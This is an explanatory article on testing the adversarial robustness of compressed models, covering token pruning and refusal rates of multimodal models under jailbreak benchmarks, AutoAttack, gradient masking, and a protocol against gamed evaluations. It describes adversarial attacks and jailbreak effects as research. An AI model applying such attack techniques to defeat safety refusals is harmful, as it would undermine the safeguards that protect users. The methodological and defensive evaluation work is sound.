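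Masking suspicious parts of the picture worked poorly against CAA. When the defender masked the regions that the model ranked highest, the gap fell from 57.6 to 16.2 points, but compressed accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 84.08% to 65.54%. Masking low-ranked or random regions lowered clean accuracy less but left gaps of 47 to 53 points.

### When dropping tokens helps

Some researchers have found that dropping image tokens makes a model safer. Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* that image tokens that fit the text poorly confuse the language model and weaken its refusals. They removed the image tokens that the second half of the text attended to least. On Qwen2.5-VL, the average refusal rate for harmful requests across three test sets rose from 20.38% to 33.67%, and the share of harmless replies from 39.97% to 50.09%.

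Dropping tokens was not enough by itself. FastV also removes tokens that receive little attention, but it left the average share of harmless replies at 39.83%. On the SafeBench test set, it cut refusals from 19.00% to zero. Gu and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the layer and were best on SafeBench between layers 13 and 17. They used held-out examples to choose the layer for each test set. When they used layer 14 throughout, refusals on SafeBench still rose to 30.50%, but on MM-SafetyBench they rose only from 33.65% to 35.58%.

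Part of the gain may come from the pruned model's poorer reading. SafeBench presents the harmful request as writing inside the picture, and pruning lowered the model's score on a separate reading test from 861 to 753. Gu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry", so they would also have counted an apology for being unable to read the request. Poor reading can't be the whole explanation, though, because FastV also lowered the reading score, to 799, but produced no refusals.

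These experiments concern refusals, whereas CAA and CIRA cause wrong answers. Gu and colleagues ran only one test with altered pixels, and it reused images built on an older, uncompressed model. The unpruned Qwen2.5-VL refused 90% to 93% of those requests, and the pruned version refused 97% to 99%. The attack mostly failed even without pruning, so the test doesn't show how the pruned model would respond to a direct attack on its ranking.

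*Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) supports Gu and colleagues only in part. In its tests, most pruning methods made models less safe as they removed more tokens. The exception was query-based compression, which improved safety even when it removed up to 99.8% of the tokens. The paper proposes that the other methods reduce safety because removing harmless background concentrates the model's attention on the few harmful tokens that remain. Putting some harmless tokens back and shifting attention towards them cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks by up to 62%. Gu and colleagues improved refusals by taking tokens out, so the effect on safety seems to depend more on which tokens the model loses than on how many.

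## How can a robustness test be kept from being gamed by the compression objective?

Engineers who compress a model decide what to remove by optimizing some measure of quality. If that measure includes a robustness test, they may end up with a model that suits the test but is no harder to fool. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A compressed model can pass a test without being robust for several reasons:

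- The engineers used the same attack or score to decide what to remove.
- They made many compressed versions and kept the one that scored best.
- Compression distorted the gradients or confidence scores that the attack follows, as it may have done with quantized BERT.
- The tester attacked a different version of the model, such as the original or a copy without the final rounding.
- Accuracy on unaltered inputs fell as well, which can lower the attack success rate without any gain in robustness.

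### Pruning by a robustness measure

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, decide how much to prune each layer by estimating how much the network's robustness depends on it. Their method works as follows:

1. The engineer attacks the original network with FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, and records the average error on the altered images. The limit is 8/255.
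2. Taking one layer at a time, the engineer shifts its weights slightly in the direction that most increases this error. The layer's module robustness sensitivity (MRS) is the resulting rise:

$$\text{MRS}(l) = L_{adv}(W_l^{shifted}) - L_{adv}(W_l^{original})$$

3. Layers with a low sensitivity lose more of their channels, and layers with a high one lose fewer.
4. The engineer fine-tunes the pruned network on adversarial examples, which in the default version come from PGD with the same limit.

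Suppose three layers have sensitivities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. An engineer wants to remove half the channels on average, with each layer losing between 20% and 80% before a final rescaling. The rule in the paper's appendix then removes about 74%, 57% and 19% of the layers' channels, respectively.

This is a sensible way to prune, but it limits what can count as evidence afterwards. Any errors that FGSM or PGD still cause in the pruned network are real, but withstanding these attacks means little, because the engineer pruned and trained the network to do so. In an independent test, survival under these attacks, a good sensitivity score and results on the images used for pruning therefore can't count as evidence of robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Bai and colleagues report only accuracy under FGSM and PGD. On other datasets they also used AutoAttack, but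 two of its four attacks are versions of PGD.

In their Tiny-ImageNet experiments, a ResNet-50 pruned to about a quarter of its original computation kept 7.46% accuracy under PGD after ordinary fine-tuning and 21.30% after adversarial fine-tuning. When sensitivity also set the pruning ratios, accuracy rose to 25.26%, with slightly less compression. Most of the gain therefore came from adversarial fine-tuning, and the last four points were measured under an attack from the same family that the method uses.

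### The best of many candidates

Suppose engineers make 50 pruned versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 40% under some attack, and test each on 500 inputs. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one result, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. If the chance errors are independent, the highest of 50 results lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The winner would therefore seem to be about 45% accurate under attack, although it is no better than the others.

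Engineers usually test every version on the same inputs. Some inputs are easy or hard for all the versions, so part of the chance error raises or lowers all 50 results together and doesn't affect which version wins. If the results have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected advantage is multiplied by √(1−ρ), which makes it about 3.5 points when ρ is 0.5 and 2.2 points when ρ is 0.8.

Testing on new inputs removes the advantage a model gets from being chosen for its results on the old ones, as long as the engineers don't use the new inputs to choose again. *HYDRA*, for example, tuned its settings on a tenth of the training images and kept the test images for the final result.

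Testing on new inputs doesn't correct for differences in how well the attack works on each pruned version. An attack may work less well on some versions, perhaps because their gradients happen to be less informative. If this effect has a standard deviation of 3 points across versions, the best of 50 would look almost 7 points better than average, even with unlimited inputs. The tester needs a different kind of attack to expose the error.

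### A common test for pruned networks

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods that prune networks while trying to keep them robust. By its count, only nine had AutoAttack results (its table marks ten), though a few methods were older than AutoAttack. Three of the original tests ran PGD for fewer than ten steps, and only HYDRA's showed how robustness changed across several perturbation sizes.

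They then tested 11 methods with usable code under the same conditions. They pruned ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks to the same levels on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ran AutoAttack on the whole test set with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also used an attack that searches for the smallest harmful change to each image, because a single run shows how accuracy falls as the limit grows.

The table compares published results with the benchmark's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 90% of individual weights removed, except that the published RADMM figure is for a network with 93.75% removed.

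| Method | Published accuracy under PGD | Benchmark accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | 50.97% | 46.49% |
| TwinRep | 49.30% | 42.93% |
| RobustBird | 49.09% | 43.35% |
| RADMM | 47.00% | 43.68% |

In the benchmark, TwinRep fell from second place to last, and RADMM rose from last to second. The bottom three are within a point of each other, so their order is uncertain, but TwinRep's published lead of 2.3 points over RADMM disappeared. Across all such comparisons, the published figures were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the benchmark's. Piras and Pintor's team attributes this to weaker attacks in the original papers. Some of the difference may come from retraining, since the team recreated the pruned networks, and its results for two other methods were about 5 and 15 points below the published ones.

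The ranking also depended on the size of the permitted change. Among the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust against small changes and HYDRA against large ones. FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the size that most papers test.

Piras and colleagues tested a simple baseline that deletes the smallest weights and uses a formula called LAMP to decide how many to remove from each layer. On ResNet-18 with 90% of the weights removed, it kept 42.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, a higher accuracy than three of the ten elaborate methods in the same comparison.

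Bai and colleagues later compared their own results with figures copied from this benchmark. Their VGG-16, with about half removed, kept 55.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the best unpruned VGG-16 in the benchmark kept 45.09%. Such a large gain needs checking, because their unpruned ResNet, which apparently had only ordinary training, kept 10.96%. Ordinary networks usually keep almost nothing at this limit, so their attack may have missed errors. The compression levels may not match either, because the percentages they list as sparsity are the same as those they give elsewhere for the reduction in computation, while the benchmark counts weights or filters.

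The benchmark includes no vision Transformers. Piras and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet combined work on pruning these models with work on their robustness.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The standard version runs four attacks in a fixed order:

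1. AutoPGD increases the usual training error, −log *p*<sub>y</sub>, and halves its step size when progress stalls.
2. A targeted AutoPGD tries to turn the image into one wrong class at a time, starting with those that have the highest logits.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that alters the label. It repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies, moves there and pulls the image back towards the original.
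4. Square Attack changes random squares and uses only the model's scores.

Each of the four attacks runs only on the images where the previous ones failed, so an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

The targeted attack increases

$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where *z*<sub>y</sub> is the logit of the correct class, *z*<sub>t</sub> is that of the target class, and *z*<sub>(k)</sub> is the *k*-th largest logit. Suppose the logits are 8, 5, 2 and 0, the correct class comes first and the attacker targets the second. The value is −3/7. If the logits were all 100 times larger, it would still be −3/7, so overconfidence can't hide the direction of the attack. The ordinary training error would round to zero and leave no gradient to follow. The formula needs at least four classes, so it can't be used on a model that only labels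 film reviews positive or negative.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining four different attacks. Some attacks fail badly on some classifiers, although at least one of the four always worked well in their tests. Two attacks that leave a model with the same overall accuracy may also fool it on different images.

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so a developer can't choose weak ones. But the settings are public, so a developer can run AutoAttack on many candidate models and keep the one that scores best.

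HYDRA's original and pruned networks lost about the same amount of accuracy when AutoAttack replaced PGD. Running PGD from 100 random starting points also lowered their accuracy about equally, by 0.7 points for the original VGG-16 and 0.6 for the version with 95% of its weights removed. If pruning had masked the gradients, the stronger attacks should have lowered the pruned network's accuracy much more than the original's.

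In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, three adversarially trained models and a sparse ResNet-18 known for masked gradients. The ResNet keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, much as token dropping keeps only the highest-ranking tokens. The table gives the share of images that the attacks had broken after each stage, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Query counts include both forward and backward passes.

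| Attacks run so far | Robust vision Transformer | Queries per image | Sparse ResNet-18 | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 40.3% | 195 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + targeted AutoPGD | 41.8% | 1,262 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 41.9% | 2,848 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 41.9% | 5,755 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

The last two attacks more than quadrupled the queries on the robust Transformer and found almost nothing new, but Square Attack added 10.9 points on the sparse network. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the first two attacks on standard robust models and all four when a tester suspects masking. There is good reason to suspect masking in a model that rounds its activations or drops tokens, so testers should keep Square Attack for such models.

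### A protocol for testing compressed models

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences, and much of it applies to compression. A test that the compression objective can't easily game would go as follows:

1. *Fix the threat model before compressing anything.* The tester writes down which changes the attacker may make, what the attacker can see and what counts as success. Otherwise, as Carlini and colleagues argue, there may be no experiment that could prove the claim wrong. For text models, this includes the rules for replacing words.

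2. *Choose one compressed model and attack the version that users will run.* This means the same file and software, with the same rounding, token dropping and image resizing. Any of these steps can create or hide errors.

3. *Keep some inputs and whole families of attacks away from the engineers.* If they used PGD to prune or to choose a winner, a slightly different gradient attack is not independent. A decision-based attack is a better check because it doesn't need the gradients or scores that compression may have distorted.

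4. *Use several kinds of attack on both models.* Compression can hamper some kinds more than others, so the tester combines score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks with gradient attacks that use smooth substitutes for rounding. For transfer to a robust target, the surrogate should also be robust, as Djilani and colleagues found, and the examples should fool it with high confidence rather than barely cross its decision boundary.

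5. *Design at least one attack for the model under test.* Standard attacks with default settings were developed against older models and may fail on a new one for reasons that an attacker could work around. For a model that drops tokens, the obvious choice is an attack on the token ranking.

6. *Count an input as broken if any attack breaks it.* Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 and 2 out of four, and another fools it on images 2 and 3. Each leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 25%. If the tester reports only the stronger attack's average, the model looks twice as robust as the evidence allows.

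7. *Give the attacks a fair chance on each model.* The tester searches for the temperature that most helps score-based attacks, separately for the original and the compressed model, and raises the query budget until accuracy stops falling. If doubling the budget still lowers accuracy on one of the models, the test has ended too early.

8. *Check that the attacks work.* With an L-infinity limit of 128/255, an attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. An attack that leaves much more accuracy than that is faulty. The tester should also apply the same rounding or token dropping to an ordinary model that is easy to fool. If the attacks fail on that one too, compression has blocked them.

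9. *Compare both models on the same inputs.* The tester reports accuracy on unaltered inputs, robust accuracy, attack success rate and an interval for the difference. If the original serves as a check on suspicious inputs, the tester should also count compression-specific failures.

10. *Include fair alternatives.* If the compressed model had extra adversarial training, the original should get the same. A cheap pruning method at the same size shows whether a complicated one was worth the effort.

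### A gain that disappears

In a hypothetical example, engineers adversarially train a small vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and remove half its weights. They use PGD at 8/255 to guide the pruning, make 50 versions and keep the one that does best on 500 images. Under PGD, the original model is 40.0% accurate and the chosen version is 47.0% accurate. The engineers then quantize the chosen version to 8 bits for use on phones.

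A separate tester gets the original model, the pruned model and 2,000 new images. On unaltered images, the original is 78.0% accurate and the 8-bit pruned model is 76.5% accurate. The tester attacks the 8-bit version from the third row of the table onward, and each row from the fourth onward adds attacks to those in the rows before it.

| Test | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' PGD on the 500 selection images | 40.0% | 47.0% |
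| Same attack on 2,000 new images | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Same attack on the 8-bit version, with substitute gradients | 40.3% | 42.9% |
| + targeted AutoPGD | 38.4% | 39.6% |
| + Square Attack at the best temperature | 38.2% | 37.7% |
| + decision-based attack and transferred examples | 38.1% | 37.0% |

Four points of the seven-point gain disappear on new images, so they were probably due to luck in choosing the winner. The remaining three points mostly reflect better robustness to PGD, the attack that guided the pruning, and they disappear under attacks the engineers had not used.

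Plain PGD, without substitute gradients, would have made the 8-bit model look misleadingly robust, because it leaves the model at 68% accuracy. But it also barely harms an ordinary vision Transformer with the same rounding, which shows that the high accuracy comes from a weak attack.

In the final row, the original still classifies 762 images correctly and the pruned model 740. They share 630 of these. Another 132 survive only on the original and 110 only on the pruned model. With *b* = 132, *c* = 110 and *n* = 2,000, the standard error of the difference is

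$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 0.0078$$

The pruned model is 1.1 points less accurate under attack, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. If the tester had used different images for each model, the interval would have been about twice as wide. The attack success rates are also almost equal, at 51.2% for the original and 51.6% for the pruned model.

The test gives no evidence that pruning helped, but it doesn't establish that it did harm. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of images, not for errors that every attack missed, which might be more common on one model than the other.

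### What the test costs

In tests by Melis and colleagues, the first two parts of AutoAttack took about 23 minutes for 1,000 images on the large vision Transformer with one graphics processor, and all four parts took about 1 hour and 41 minutes. Testers can save time by running the faster attacks first and the slower ones only on images the model still classifies correctly. In the invented case, fewer than 800 of the 2,000 images reach Square Attack on each model. With 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack needs at most 8 million queries per model, which take a little over two hours at 1,000 images per second. Searching for the best temperature adds time, but the search can use a shorter attack on fewer images.

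Engineers can't run the full test on every candidate, but they don't need to. They can use a quick attack to choose among the 50 versions, as long as they run the full test afterwards with new inputs and other kinds of attack.

People's time can limit robustness testing more than computing power does. Carlini and colleagues mention that the researchers who tested nine defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Compression researchers can spare others this work by releasing the exact compressed model they tested and the code to run it.

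### No list of attacks is complete

A model could pass all these steps and still fail under an attack that nobody has tried. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on their own checklist. RobustBench allows for this problem by listing each model's best-known robust accuracy beside its result under AutoAttack. Its ranking covers more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That paper's own method assembles collections of attacks automatically, which may find better combinations than people do, but each collection is still finite.

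Engineers can also optimize for a fixed protocol. Once they know which attacks the tester held back, they can choose the next model by how well it resists those attacks. Testers therefore need new inputs for each test and should change some of the attacks.

Certification avoids part of this problem. A correct proof of robustness holds even if engineers optimized the model to satisfy it, whereas passing an attack is weaker evidence if they optimized the model to pass it. A proof can also show which of two models is more robust. If attacks reduce the original model's accuracy to 38% and a proof guarantees 41% for the compressed model on the same inputs, the compressed model is more robust on those inputs, and no later attack can change that.

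One method, randomized smoothing, needs only the model's labels, so it also works when a model rounds its activations. The tester adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, no change within a certain L2 distance can alter the result of the vote. Sampling leaves a small, known chance that this guarantee is wrong. *HYDRA* used 10,000 noisy copies per image and an L2 limit that covers every L-infinity change up to 2/255. The certified accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was 61.1% before pruning, 60.7% with 90% of the weights removed and 54.4% with 99% removed.

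These are lower bounds, so they can't rank the three networks by true robustness. They do show that pruning 90% of the weights caused little loss of certified accuracy, though only for changes a quarter of the usual size. The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network, so to get it a phone would have to run the compressed model many times per image, which could cancel the savings from compression. A proof covers only the inputs that the tester checked. If the engineers used those inputs to choose their model, luck can still make its certified accuracy higher than it would be on new inputs.
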